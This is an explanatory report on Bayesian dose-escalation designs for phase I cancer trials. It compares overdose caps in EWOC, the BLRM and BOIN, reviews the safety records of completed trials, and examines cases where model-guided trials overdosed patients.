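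Suppose the trial goes to dose 4 and two of the three patients there have a DLT. The weight of the toxic hypothesis rises from 20 to 51 percent, and the cap sends the trial back to dose 1. The CRM would go down only to dose 3, where the average risk is now 32 percent. If none of the three has a DLT, the CRM would jump to dose 7, but the overdose probability at dose 5 falls only to 31 percent, so the cap keeps the next cohort at dose 4.

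### The Bayesian logistic regression model

Pharmaceutical statisticians often apply an overdose cap to a slightly different model, the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), from Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008), in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials*. If p is the DLT risk at a given dose, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = log A + B × log(dose / reference dose).

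The reference dose is any convenient fixed dose. At that dose the last term is zero, so A is the odds of a DLT. B sets how steeply the odds rise with dose, and doubling the dose multiplies them by 2 to the power of B. For example, if the reference dose is 100 mg, A is 0.5 and B is 1, the DLT risk is 20 percent at 50 mg, 33 percent at 100 mg and 50 percent at 200 mg.

Both parameters have a prior, which can be very broad. Zhang and colleagues centre the prior on these values in their simulations, but make it so broad that the 95 percent range for the DLT risk at 100 mg runs from about 1 to 96 percent.

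Investigators using the BLRM target a range of DLT rates rather than a single rate. They divide the possible rates into intervals, for example below 16 percent (underdose), 16 to 33 percent (on target) and above 33 percent (overdose). After each cohort they refit the model and calculate, for every dose, the probability that its true rate lies in each interval. They rule out any dose whose overdose probability exceeds the cap, usually 25 or 30 percent, and give the remaining dose that is most likely to be on target. The original version split the overdose interval into "excessive" and "unacceptable" toxicity, which keeps some information about how bad an overdose might be, but Zhang and colleagues note that trials may merge the two.

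The same 25 percent cap therefore means something different here. A dose with a true toxicity rate of 30 percent is an overdose in an EWOC trial with a target of 25 percent, but is on target in a BLRM trial with the interval above. Zhang and colleagues warn that people often mistake the upper end of the interval for the target. In the three-hypothesis example, moving the boundary from 30 to 33 percent makes dose 2 acceptable before any data are collected, because its risk under the toxic hypothesis is 32 percent.

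The BLRM also relies on its cap, as the same example shows after three patients without a DLT. Dose 7 is now the most likely to be on target, with a probability of 43 percent, because its risk is 20 percent if the drug is mild. But it also has a 57 percent probability of being an overdose. Without the cap, the selection rule would move the next cohort from the lowest dose to the highest. Among the doses the cap allows, doses 3 and 4 tie for the highest probability of being on target, at 37 percent each.

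EWOC selects the dose whose risk just reaches the cap, while the BLRM only requires the risk to stay below the cap and doesn't penalize doses far below it. Zhang and colleagues think this is the main reason for the BLRM's reputation for excessive caution.

### Interval designs and their elimination rules

Some newer designs have no dose-toxicity curve and use overdose probabilities in nearly the opposite way. Like the 3+3 design, they decide mainly from the results at the current dose, but they have a stated target.

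The best known is the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN). *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) describes its rule, which compares the observed share of patients with a DLT to two fixed boundaries. For a target of 30 percent, the trial moves to a higher dose if the share is 23.6 percent or less, moves to a lower dose if it is 35.8 percent or more, and otherwise stays at the same dose. The boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision, assuming the true rate is either on target or a set distance above or below it, by default 40 percent of the target.

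The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI) calculates the posterior probability that the current dose is too low, on target or too high, and divides each probability by the width of its interval of DLT rates. It then raises, keeps or lowers the dose according to which result is largest. The keyboard design splits the range of DLT rates into intervals of equal width, called keys, and raises, keeps or lowers the dose depending on whether the most probable key is below, at or above the target.

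None of these rules caps the overdose probability of the next dose. Each of the three designs adds an elimination rule, which permanently drops a dose and all higher ones once the data show that the dose is almost certainly too toxic, usually meaning a 95 percent posterior probability that its DLT rate exceeds the target. An elimination rule can allow doses that EWOC would veto, because EWOC requires a dose to be probably safe.

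The gap between 25 and 95 percent is wide in practice. The table assumes a target DLT rate of 30 percent and a flat prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

| DLTs in three patients | Probability that the dose is an overdose | Would a 25% cap allow the dose? | BOIN's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | Yes, barely | Move up |
| 1 | 65% | No | Stay |
| 2 | 92% | No | Move down, but keep the dose available |
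| 3 | 99% | No | Move down and drop the dose |

Keeping a suspect dose available can help a trial find the right dose. Yuan and colleagues described a hypothetical trial with five dose levels in which two of the first three patients at level 4 had a DLT. The trial went back to level 3, where the next three patients had none, and then returned to level 4. Overall, 5 of 17 patients at level 4 had a DLT, or 29 percent, almost exactly the target. The 3+3 design would have stopped after the first two DLTs and recommended level 3. Even an elimination threshold of 90 percent would have dropped level 4 permanently. Two DLTs in three patients are weak evidence against a dose, though a hypothetical trial can't show how often such a dose turns out to be close to the target.

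The table also shows why an interval design couldn't simply adopt a 25 percent cap. With a flat prior, an untried dose has a 70 percent probability of being an overdose, so the cap would forbid every first step up, however well patients had tolerated the doses below. EWOC and the BLRM avoid this because their curves use good results at lower doses to reduce the estimated risk at the next one. A low cap can allow something new only by extrapolation, so the accuracy of the curve limits how well the cap protects patients.

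## How safe and how accurate have model-guided trials been?

Completed trials guided by a dose-toxicity model have had about as many dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) as trials that used the traditional rules. They may have given fewer patients doses too low to help, but the evidence for that is weak. Nobody can measure directly how often they found the right dose, because the true maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of a real drug is never known.

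### Fifty-three model-guided trials

Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, reviewed 53 cancer trials published between January 2003 and September 2013 that used a form of the continual reassessment method (CRM) or escalation with overdose control (EWOC). The trials enrolled 25 to 35 patients on average, took about two years and tested five dose levels. On average, 18 percent of patients had a DLT, compared with 36 percent among those treated at dose levels above the MTD.

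Iasonos and Wages's *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods* reports that, on average, 41 percent of patients in the same trials received a dose below the MTD, 39 percent received the MTD, and 19 percent, or 4.7 patients per trial, received a dose above it. The trials targeted an average DLT rate of 26 percent.

If every trial had been of average size, about 250 people would have received an overdose, and about 90 of them would have had a DLT. Those 90 would account for more than a third of all DLTs. Among patients treated at or below the MTD, the DLT rate would have been about 14 percent.

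These figures are fairly reassuring about safety. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, since the overall DLT rate was below the target partly because two patients in five received a low dose. A trial that never left its starting dose would probably have had an even lower rate.

Iasonos and O'Quigley also report that 74 percent of patients received either the MTD or a level next to it. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only five levels. If the MTD is the middle level, a trial that spread its patients evenly over all five would give 60 percent of them the MTD or a level next to it.

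The review also contains little evidence about the overdose cap itself, because only 12 of the 53 trials used EWOC. Another 23 used the original CRM, and 18 used variants of it, such as versions for side effects that appear late. The 19 percent share of overdoses is below the usual 25 percent cap, but most of the trials behind that figure had no such cap. Starting at a low dose and raising it gradually probably gave patients much of their protection.

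### Comparison with rule-based trials

For the 3+3 design, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a review of 41 completed trials of targeted drugs. About 45 percent of the patients received too low a dose and about 20 percent too high a dose, which leaves roughly 35 percent at the maximum tolerated dose.

| Dose received | 53 model-guided trials | 41 trials with the 3+3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below the MTD | 41% | about 45% |
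| At the MTD | 39% | about 35% |
| Above the MTD | 19% | about 20% |

The two records are almost the same, possibly because some of the 3+3 trials included expansion cohorts, extra patients who receive the chosen dose after escalation ends. The 3+3 trials averaged 44 patients, about three times as many as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues needed in simulations of the design. Extra patients at the MTD would make the 3+3 rule look better at reaching it than it was.

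Van Brummelen, Huitema and colleagues (2016) made a more direct comparison in *The performance of model-based versus rule-based phase I clinical trials in oncology*, which examined 172 trials of targeted drugs published over two years. They noted that simulations had favoured model-based designs but that nobody had confirmed this advantage in real trials.

| Outcome | Model-based trials | Rule-based trials | p-value |
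|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a DLT | 13% | 14% | not given |
| Patients below the recommended dose | 31% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Duration of the trial | 26 months | 36 months | 0.25 |

A p-value of 0.73 means that if the two kinds of design performed equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 73 percent of the time. The ten-month difference in duration could also easily be due to chance. The model-based group was probably very small, since 5 to 7 percent of trials in other reviews from around that time used a model, which would be nine to twelve of the 172.

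Van Brummelen and colleagues nevertheless call the time saving clinically relevant and recommend model-based designs. These data give little reason to believe that the saving is as large as ten months, though that much time would certainly matter to patients waiting for a drug. The similar DLT rates are more useful, because the early CRM could recommend very large jumps in dose. The data show no sign that trials with a model harmed more patients.

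Equal DLT rates don't show that two designs are equally good, though. Li and colleagues found that the rates in trials from 2020 to 2022 differed significantly between designs, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the difference. CRM trials usually aim for a DLT rate of 20 to 30 percent, while the 3+3 rule usually accepts one DLT in six patients at the MTD. A properly working trial with a higher target should have more DLTs.

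### Overdoses measured against an estimate

Reviewers have to count overdoses and underdoses against each trial's own estimate of the MTD, so a wrong estimate also makes the count wrong.

Suppose a drug's true DLT rate is 25 percent at dose 3, which is the target rate, and 45 percent at dose 4. Ten patients take dose 3 and eight take dose 4. If the investigators correctly name dose 3 as the MTD, a reviewer will count the eight patients at dose 4 as overdosed. But there is about a 22 percent chance that no more than two of those eight have a DLT. The investigators might then name dose 4 as the MTD, and the reviewer would count no overdoses, even though the same eight people had taken the same dose. The next trial would then start from a dose that is far too toxic.

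The French leukaemia trial counts as having no overdoses because no patient took more than its declared maximum tolerated dose, but the true risk of dose-limiting toxicity at that dose could have been far above the target.

The 36 percent DLT rate above the MTD has a different problem. Investigators often classify a dose as above the MTD because they saw DLTs there, which inflates the observed rate. The 3+3 rule, for example, rejects a dose only after at least two DLTs in three or six patients, so the observed rate at a rejected dose is always at least 33 percent, even if the true rate is 15 percent. A model reduces this bias by using the results from every dose, but some of it remains.

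The share of patients treated at the declared MTD can also make a model look better than it is. If a CRM trial settles early on the wrong dose, most of its patients will receive that dose and the investigators will declare it the MTD, so the trial will score well on this measure.

Li and colleagues found that 48 percent of the dose-escalation trials they reviewed never reached an MTD, which leaves no threshold for counting overdoses. The review of 41 trials with the 3+3 rule covered only trials that reached one, so it probably overstates how often the rule leads to overdoses in general.

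Claims about accuracy therefore have to come from simulations. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* cites simulations as evidence that models expose fewer patients to doses that are too high or too low. Iasonos and Wages say that models find the MTD more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for older methods. Calculating these rates also requires knowing the true MTD.

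### Differences between the trials

Drugs were not randomly assigned to trial designs. Investigators who work with a statistician, or who are testing an unusually complicated drug, may be more likely to choose a model-guided design. Of the 53 model-guided trials, 46 percent tested combinations of treatments, where doctors may already know one of the drugs well.

Trials can also differ in how many dose levels they explore. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs and found a median of six levels explored with the 3+3 rule and ten with a modified CRM. Exploring more levels tends to put more patients on low doses under any design. Differences like these could hide a real advantage of model-guided designs or make one appear where there is none.

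Literature reviews also miss unpublished trials. A company that abandons a drug because of its side effects has less reason to write up the first trial, so the missing trials may include some of the worst. Even published trials are easy to overlook. Iasonos and O'Quigley's database search produced 64 records, and they found another 39 by other means.

Patients don't always receive the dose that a model recommends. The leukaemia investigators refused to jump to the highest dose. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, FDA's final guidance on adaptive trials allows a monitoring committee's recommendations to depart from the planned algorithm. Iasonos and Wages describe a more extreme case among the 53 trials. The model recommended the highest dose, 50 mg, after each of the first 16 patients, none of whom had a DLT, but those patients received between 1 and 10 mg.

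The safety record therefore comes from models under human supervision. If investigators usually intervene to lower the dose, as they did in these two cases, the models alone would have overdosed more people. Iasonos and Wages don't think a well-designed CRM needs such corrections. They call only three of the 53 trials problematic, and blame cohort size, the choice of prior and the DLT observation period.

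A fair comparison of the designs would need many drugs, each randomly assigned to a design, and even then nobody would know the true MTDs. In November 2026, Riviere and colleagues still found that researchers had rarely shown an advantage for the newer designs under real trial conditions.

### How many trials use these designs

Investigators adopted the new designs slowly. Li and colleagues cite reviews in which the designs made up 1.6 percent of phase I cancer trials from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4 percent from 2008 to 2014. An abstract from ACCC, a US association of cancer centres, covers 353 trials that began enrolling patients between 2010 and 2020, only one of which used the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN).

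Riviere and colleagues cite a review by Bhamidipati and colleagues of industry-sponsored trials with protocols from 2021 to 2024, in which BOIN had become almost as common as the 3+3 rule.

| Review | Trials counted | 3+3 | Newer statistical designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* | 84 trials of targeted drugs, 2000–2010 | 49% | 7% (modified CRM) |
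| ACCC | 353 trials that began in 2010–2020 | 80% | 11% |
| Li and colleagues | Trials published in 2020–2022 | 74% | 11% |
| Bhamidipati and colleagues, cited by Riviere and colleagues | Industry protocols, 2021–2024 | 40% | 32% for BOIN alone |

In the sample of 367 trials that Bhamidipati, Vivek Subbiah and their co-authors studied, the share with a Bayesian design rose from 48 to 75 percent, according to Subbiah's summary in OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*.

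The last two rows of the table cover overlapping years but give very different results. Delay probably explains part of the difference, since a trial published in 2021 may have been designed five years earlier. Bhamidipati and colleagues also looked only at industry trials, and companies can more easily afford statisticians. The change isn't universal even among protocols. Of the 58 cancer protocols in *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, 42 used a counting rule, seven used an interval design such as BOIN, and only four used a full model.

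Much of the recent growth comes from BOIN, which doesn't cap the overdose probability of the next dose, so the use of Bayesian designs has grown much faster than the use of an explicit veto. Convenience seems to be a large part of BOIN's appeal. Investigators can work out all its decisions before the trial and follow them from a table, almost as they would with the 3+3 rule. With a full model, they have to refit it after every cohort, and Li and colleagues note that many practitioners regard it as a black box.

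The availability of software also matters. Riviere and colleagues counted 491 papers that proposed new dose-finding designs or extended old ones. In 2010, about 30 percent of the papers with a new design or method offered any code or application, and in recent years only about half have.

### What regulators have accepted

In December 2021, FDA declared BOIN "fit for purpose" as a method for finding the MTD in phase I trials, and the design is on FDA's public list of such tools. FDA's *Determination Letter* covers only the version of BOIN that starts by giving equal probability to a dose being too low, on target or too high. FDA's reviewers had found technical problems in the original derivation. The inventors revised it, and FDA recommended that they publish a correction.

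FDA based its evaluation of BOIN on the mathematics, simulations and the statistical literature. It concluded that BOIN generally performed well in the simulations, but added that other designs may have too and that the results depend on the scenarios chosen. It also warned that BOIN may be inaccurate when side effects appear late, or when a higher dose of a drug combination isn't always more toxic. FDA explicitly leaves investigators free to use other methods, so its letter is not evidence that BOIN is safer than the CRM or EWOC.

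BOIN became much more popular after the decision. Riviere and colleagues think regulatory approval probably influences the choice of design, but they can't separate its effect from that of BOIN's easy-to-use software.

FDA's broader guidance on Bayesian methods, issued in January 2026, is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation" on FDA's website. Even a final version would only contain recommendations. The draft is mainly about trials that test whether a drug is safe and effective. In its one paragraph on dose-finding in cancer, FDA lists the CRM, the Bayesian logistic regression model, BOIN and other interval designs as possible methods, but doesn't rank them or set a maximum probability of overdose. The usual 25 percent cap is a convention among statisticians, and investigators have to justify their own choice.

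Europe's main document for early trials is the European Medicines Agency's guideline on first-in-human studies. A revised version took effect in February 2018, after the BIA 10-2474 disaster. Sponsors are expected to justify their dose steps and state in advance when they will stop, but the guideline doesn't prescribe a statistical design.

Europe and the United States also share guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). One of these, ICH E9, has permitted Bayesian methods since 1998 if the reasons for using them are clear and the results robust, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). A newer guideline on adaptive designs, ICH E20, was still a draft in February 2026. It discusses the benefits of Bayesian methods in more detail, but only for the later trials that confirm whether a drug works.

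## Why did some model-guided trials overdose their patients?

Most model-guided trials were about as safe as trials with the traditional rules, but a few went badly wrong. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2012) went through several published trials cohort by cohort and recalculated the model's recommendations. In one trial, half the patients had a DLT. In another, the CRM recommended a higher dose after both patients in a cohort had DLTs. Both trials skipped dose levels after a run of patients without DLTs. Their estimates for the higher levels came from an assumed curve, because nobody had taken those doses.

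### A jump from level 3 to level 6

Mathew, Thall and colleagues (2004), in *Platelet-derived growth factor receptor inhibitor imatinib mesylate and docetaxel*, gave men with advanced prostate cancer a fixed dose of the targeted drug imatinib, plus the chemotherapy drug docetaxel weekly at one of six dose levels. The target risk was 30 percent, and the skeleton was 7, 16, 30, 40, 46 and 53 percent. As in the 1990 version of the CRM, the trial started at the dose whose guessed risk matched the target, here level 3. The design used cohorts of six and had no rule against skipping levels.

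| Cohort | Level | Docetaxel dose | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 mg/m² | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 45 mg/m² | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 mg/m² | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 mg/m² | 3 of 6 |

The investigators cut the second cohort short after three of its four patients had DLTs. In all, 11 of 22 patients had a DLT, most often severe fatigue or nausea. Mathew and colleagues' totals for each dose agree with this account. They named level 3 as the MTD because 3 of the 12 patients there had a DLT.

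The jump followed from the model. The exponential prior from 1990 gives the same risk estimates that Oron and Hoff recalculated for this trial, so we can also use it to calculate the estimates after the first cohort.

| Level | Guess before the trial | Average risk after six patients without a DLT at level 3 | Probability of an overdose | DLTs in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 11% | 6% | 3 of 12 |
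| 4 | 40% | 17% | 15% | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 46% | 21% | 25% | nobody took it |
| 6 | 53% | 27% | 39% | 3 of 4 |

The CRM chose level 6 because its average was closest to 30 percent. A 25 percent cap on the probability of overdose would have ruled out level 6 but narrowly allowed level 5, at 24.6 percent. Given what happened at level 4, the cap would have helped little, because it would have relied on the same curve.

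The skeleton was too flat. If the DLT rate at level 3 is 10 percent, this curve fixes the rate at 17 percent for level 4 and 30 percent for level 6. Six patients are also far too few to establish a rate of 10 percent, because even at a true rate of 25 percent there is an 18 percent chance that none of them has a DLT. If level 3 has its eventual rate of 25 percent, the curve still implies a rate of only 35 percent at level 4. At that rate, the chance of five or more DLTs in six patients is about 2 percent.

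The last cohort is harder to explain. According to Oron and Hoff, the model by then estimated the risk at 40 percent for level 3 and 25 percent for level 2, so it recommended level 2. The investigators gave level 3 anyway, and half the cohort had a DLT. At the end of the trial the model still recommended level 2, which no patient had received. Oron and Hoff asked the consulting statistician, who could not recall why the team had not followed the model's recommendation.

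The final choice of MTD is easier to defend than the dose given to that cohort. Three DLTs in 12 patients is close to the target, and the model's final estimate of 43 percent for level 3 depends heavily on the DLTs at levels 4 and 6. With a one-parameter curve, bad results at high doses raise the estimated risk at lower doses, just as good results at low doses reduce the estimated risk at higher ones.

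### Sixteen patients without a DLT

The trial that led Neuenschwander and colleagues to develop the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) began more cautiously. It started at the lowest of 15 dose levels and at first moved up only one level at a time. But its prior put the MTD at level 10, so from the first patient the model favoured a much higher dose than the trial's rules allowed.

The first 16 patients took levels 1 to 4 without a DLT, and the CRM then recommended level 12. As a compromise between their own rule and that recommendation, the investigators skipped two levels and gave the next cohort level 7. After both patients in that cohort had a DLT, the CRM recommended level 9.

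The two DLTs lowered the model's estimate of the MTD from level 12 to level 9, which was still above the dose the patients had taken. The estimate had been so high mostly because of the prior, since 16 patients without a DLT had raised it by only two levels. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that until someone has a DLT, the curve that fits the data best has no risk at any dose, so only the prior keeps the model's risk estimates above zero.

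The investigators put the trial on hold, replaced the one-parameter curve with a two-parameter one, and changed the decision rule to penalise toxicity more heavily. The new version recommended level 6. Nine patients took that dose, and two had a DLT. Level 6 became the MTD, whereas the old model would still have selected level 8.

The second parameter was added at the same time as the decision rule changed, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed to fixing the problem. A curve with an adjustable slope can fit both safe low doses and a toxic level 7 by becoming steeper, while a one-parameter curve can do this only as far as its skeleton allows. It is also uncertain whether level 8 was too toxic. Even at a true DLT rate of 30 percent, two patients out of two would have a DLT 9 percent of the time.

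In simulations, Neuenschwander and colleagues found that the new design and the CRM performed similarly overall. They argued for the new design partly because it avoided the difficulties of the actual trial. A design can perform well on average over thousands of simulated trials and still give a recommendation that no doctor would follow.

Oron and Hoff think the problem was more fundamental than an unlucky prior. The CRM's curve was never meant to be a realistic picture of the drug, so investigators who put their real expectations into the skeleton and prior may upset the balance that makes the method work, which Oron and Hoff believe happened here.

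### A trial that kept to single steps

*Phase I trial of preoperative doxorubicin-based concurrent chemoradiation and surgical resection* (Pisters, Patel and colleagues, 2004) reports a much better result with the same kind of model. The trial came from the same cancer centre as the prostate trial, appeared in the same journal issue, and had the same target of 30 percent. Patients with soft tissue sarcomas received one of four doses of the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, together with radiation, before surgery.

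The protocol forbade skipping levels. One patient took level 1, which was unplanned, and three took level 2, all without a DLT. The remaining 23 patients took level 3, and seven of them (30 percent) had severe skin toxicity. Seven DLTs among 23 patients is as close to the target rate as possible.

The skeleton probably mattered more than the one-step rule, although Oron and Hoff present the two trials as a contrast between following that rule and neglecting it. The sarcoma trial's skeleton was 5, 20, 40 and 80 percent, with a very large step to the top level. With the trial's published prior, the average risk estimate after the first four patients is about 17 percent at level 3 and 54 percent at level 4, so the model would have chosen level 3 even if skipping levels had been allowed.

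In the prostate trial, a one-step rule would have sent the second cohort to level 4 instead of level 6. That would have spared four patients the highest dose, but the six who took level 4 would probably still have received it. If the trial had also started at level 1, at least three cohorts would have received lower doses before anyone reached level 4.

A poor skeleton doesn't always do this much damage. In *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) refer to their earlier work, in which they used six different skeletons to reanalyse a trial of the cancer drug AZD3514. All six versions of the CRM put fewer patients on toxic or ineffective doses than the 3+3 rule did. James and colleagues also note that investigators have little guidance on choosing a skeleton.

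### Coherence

Statisticians call a design coherent if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it right after a patient has none. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) extends the definition to cohorts. The dose must not go up if the share of the last cohort with a DLT was at or above the target, and must not go down if it was at or below the target. With a target of 30 percent and cohorts of three, a single DLT in the last cohort rules out an increase.

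The one-parameter CRM is coherent as long as each patient gets the dose the model has just chosen. A DLT makes the more toxic versions of the curve more probable, which raises the estimated risk at every dose. The dose with estimated risk closest to the target then stays the same or moves down.

The guarantee no longer holds if the trial starts below the model's recommended dose. In the seven-dose example with three values of a, the CRM's recommendation before any data is dose 4. If the first patient takes dose 4 and has a DLT, the recommendation falls to dose 3, which is coherent. If the investigators cautiously start the first patient at dose 1 and that patient has a DLT, the recommendation falls further, to dose 2, but the next patient would still get a higher dose than the first.

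The BLRM's predecessor trial failed in the same way. Its low starting dose and one-step rule protected the early patients but left a wide gap between the dose they took and the dose the model recommended. While such a gap remains, the CRM can recommend a higher dose after a DLT. Tighiouart and Rogatko also point out that ad hoc changes to the CRM can destroy its coherence. Wheeler showed that EWOC can lose its coherence too, because some ways of loosening the overdose cap during a trial can raise the dose after a DLT.

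Cheung gives three ways to ensure coherence. Statisticians can use a design already proved coherent. They can check every possible sequence of results before the trial, which means about 524,000 sequences for 20 patients treated one at a time, though a shortcut sometimes exists. Or they can add a rule that blocks incoherent moves, as Faries suggested for the CRM in 1994. Cheung calls this rule common and the simplest option for complicated designs, but warns that it needs checking because it can conflict with the rest of the design.

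Coherence is a modest requirement because it restricts only the direction of a move, not its size. Every move in the prostate trial was coherent, including the jump from level 3 to level 6, because nobody in the first cohort had a DLT.

Breaking coherence is not always alarming either. Interval designs base decisions on all the results at the current dose, so if the sixth patient there is the first to have a DLT, the observed rate is only 17 percent and the dose may go up. In Oron and Hoff's simulations with seven dose levels, 87 percent of trials with one interval design made at least one incoherent move. None of the CRM trials did, though their skeleton seemed well suited to preventing such moves early on. About 10 percent of the interval trials had more than nine DLTs among the last 24 of their 25 patients, compared with 5 percent of the CRM trials. A simple up-and-down rule did best,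 at 3 percent.

### The early critics and the reply

Statisticians had warned about the CRM long before the prostate trial. *A comparison of two phase I trial designs* (Korn, Midthune and colleagues, 1994) found in simulations that the CRM treated more patients at very high doses than the standard design and took longer to finish. Rubinstein and Simon, two of Korn's co-authors, add in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* that patients could be treated two or more dose levels above the MTD, where DLTs might be more serious as well as more frequent.

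One explanation is the rule that every patient gets the currently estimated maximum tolerated dose, even the first few, when the estimate is mostly guesswork. For example, one model uses a skeleton and an exponential prior from Goodman and colleagues. Under that prior, a dose with an expected dose-limiting toxicity rate of 20 percent has a 33 percent probability of a true rate above 75 percent. With a target of 20 percent, the original continual reassessment method would give the first patient that dose.

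In 1995, Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi proposed starting the trial at the usual low dose calculated from animal studies and moving up at most one level at a time. According to Rubinstein and Simon, their simulations showed that these changes removed the extra risk of DLTs and kept the CRM's gains in accuracy and efficiency.

The CRM's defenders replied in *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999). They said that Korn and colleagues had tested only a modified version of the CRM that O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher defined. When they ran the same cases with what they considered a correct CRM, it was faster and safer than the standard design.

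The reply shows that the CRM doesn't have to be more dangerous than the 3+3 rule. But if a modified version behaves so differently from the original, investigators setting up their own trial have reason to worry about small mistakes. The dispute was also about averages over simulated trials, and the French leukaemia trial and the prostate trial later showed that a CRM could recommend a jump of several dose levels after a single cohort.

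Later evidence supports Goodman on skipping levels. Zhou, Yuan and Nie (*Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs*, 2018) found in simulations that letting the CRM skip a dose substantially raised the chance of overdosing patients and did little to help find the MTD. The restrictions are now routine. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) proposes a new model, but its trials still start at the lowest dose, move up at most one level at a time, and check each new dose for coherence before anyone takes it.

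### What the repairs can and can't do

A rule that lets the dose rise only one level at a time gives little protection if the levels are far apart. Rubinstein and Simon note that Goodman and colleagues gave no guidance on how far apart the levels should be. *Phase 1 study of GSK3368715, a type I PRMT inhibitor* (El-Khoueiry, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that used the method of Neuenschwander and colleagues at 50, 100 and 200 mg. The trial quadrupled the dose without skipping a level, after treating only three patients at 50 mg and four at 100 mg, none of whom had a DLT.

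Six of the 12 patients at 200 mg had blood clots, and one of them, who had had a clot shortly before the trial, died of another in the lung. Only three of the 12 had a DLT under the original definition. That rate, 25 percent, was within the target range of 16 to 33 percent, so the data in the model did not justify a lower dose. The investigators paused the trial, resumed at 100 mg, counted serious clots as DLTs from then on, and limited each further increase to 50 mg. They also excluded patients at high risk of clots. Only one more patient had a clot, but with so many changes at once, we can't tell whether the smaller steps helped.

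Treating patients in cohorts is another repair with mixed effects. Rubinstein and Simon report that modified versions of the CRM returned to cohorts of three, partly because patients usually join these trials quickly and partly to gather more evidence between decisions. If the true DLT rate is 30 percent, the chance of seeing no DLT is 70 percent with one patient, 34 percent with three and 12 percent with six, so a lucky start is less likely to mislead a trial with larger cohorts. But a larger cohort puts more people on a bad dose before anyone reconsiders it. The prostate trial used cohorts of six, and its first cohort was probably lucky anyway. Five of the six patients in its third cohort, treated at level 4, had a DLT.

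Some designs make the early dosing decisions without the model. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a two-stage trial that treated one patient at a time while side effects stayed mild. It graded side effects from 0 (none) to 4 (a DLT) and raised the dose while the average grade at the current level was below 2. More serious side effects slowed the escalation, and the trial switched to the CRM only after the first DLT. Rubinstein and Simon describe Potter's version, which raises the dose by 50 percent at a time until a DLT occurs and then builds the curve from the trial's own data.

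This addresses the weakness of the Neuenschwander trial, where the model favoured level 12 before any DLT had occurred. It also uses moderate side effects, which a yes-or-no record leaves out and which often come before severe ones. It offers less protection if a drug's side effects go from mild to dangerous within a single dose step.

The last safeguard is human judgment, because in most trials a committee of doctors and statisticians makes the decision and uses the model's recommendation only as advice. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods* (2024) describes experts who look at the estimated risks as well as the recommended dose, and therefore proposes a coherence check for the estimates. An estimate that moves in an illogical direction after a new result could alert the committee to a faulty model, even if the recommended dose looks reasonable.

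Committees have stopped some of the worst recommendations. The leukaemia investigators refused the jump to the highest dose, and the Neuenschwander team refused level 9. But investigators in the Neuenschwander trial also chose to skip to level 7, after 16 patients had no DLT and the low doses seemed a waste of time. In the prostate trial, investigators gave the last cohort a higher dose than the model advised.

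A protocol could let the committee choose a lower dose than the model's but never a higher one. Under that rule, the last six men in the prostate trial would have received level 2. The rule would not have prevented the skip to level 7, because level 7 was five levels below the model's choice. Preventing the skip would have required a rule that limited increases to one level at a time and that the investigators could not waive.

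## When does an overdose cap become too cautious?

An overdose cap can also hold a trial at doses that are too low. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with seven dose levels. Three patients take each of the four lowest doses, and none of the twelve has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). The trial uses the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) with a target range of 16 to 33 percent and an overdose cap of 25 percent.

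| Dose | Patients with a DLT | Probability of an underdose | Probability of being on target | Probability of an overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0 of 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 25 mg | 0 of 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 50 mg | 0 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 mg | 0 of 3 | 77.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| 200 mg | nobody took it | 51.0% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| 400 mg | nobody took it | 34.4% | 19.0% | 46.7% |
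| 800 mg | nobody took it | 23.9% | 16.7% | 59.5% |

The current dose of 100 mg is very probably too low, and even 200 mg is more likely to be an underdose than an overdose. But the 29 percent probability that 200 mg is an overdose is above the cap, so the next three patients get 100 mg again.

### Where the 29 percent comes from

No patient's result counts against 200 mg. The overdose probability is high because the trial has little evidence about how steeply the risk rises with dose, which the BLRM describes with its slope, B. The absence of DLTs in twelve patients suggests that the risk at 100 mg is low, but it provides very little information about B.

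Zhang and colleagues don't state the prior used for this table, but the prior from their simulations gives almost the same result, about 30 percent at 200 mg. That prior's 95 percent range for B is 0.14 to 7, so doubling the dose might multiply the odds of a DLT by as little as 1.1 or by more than 100.

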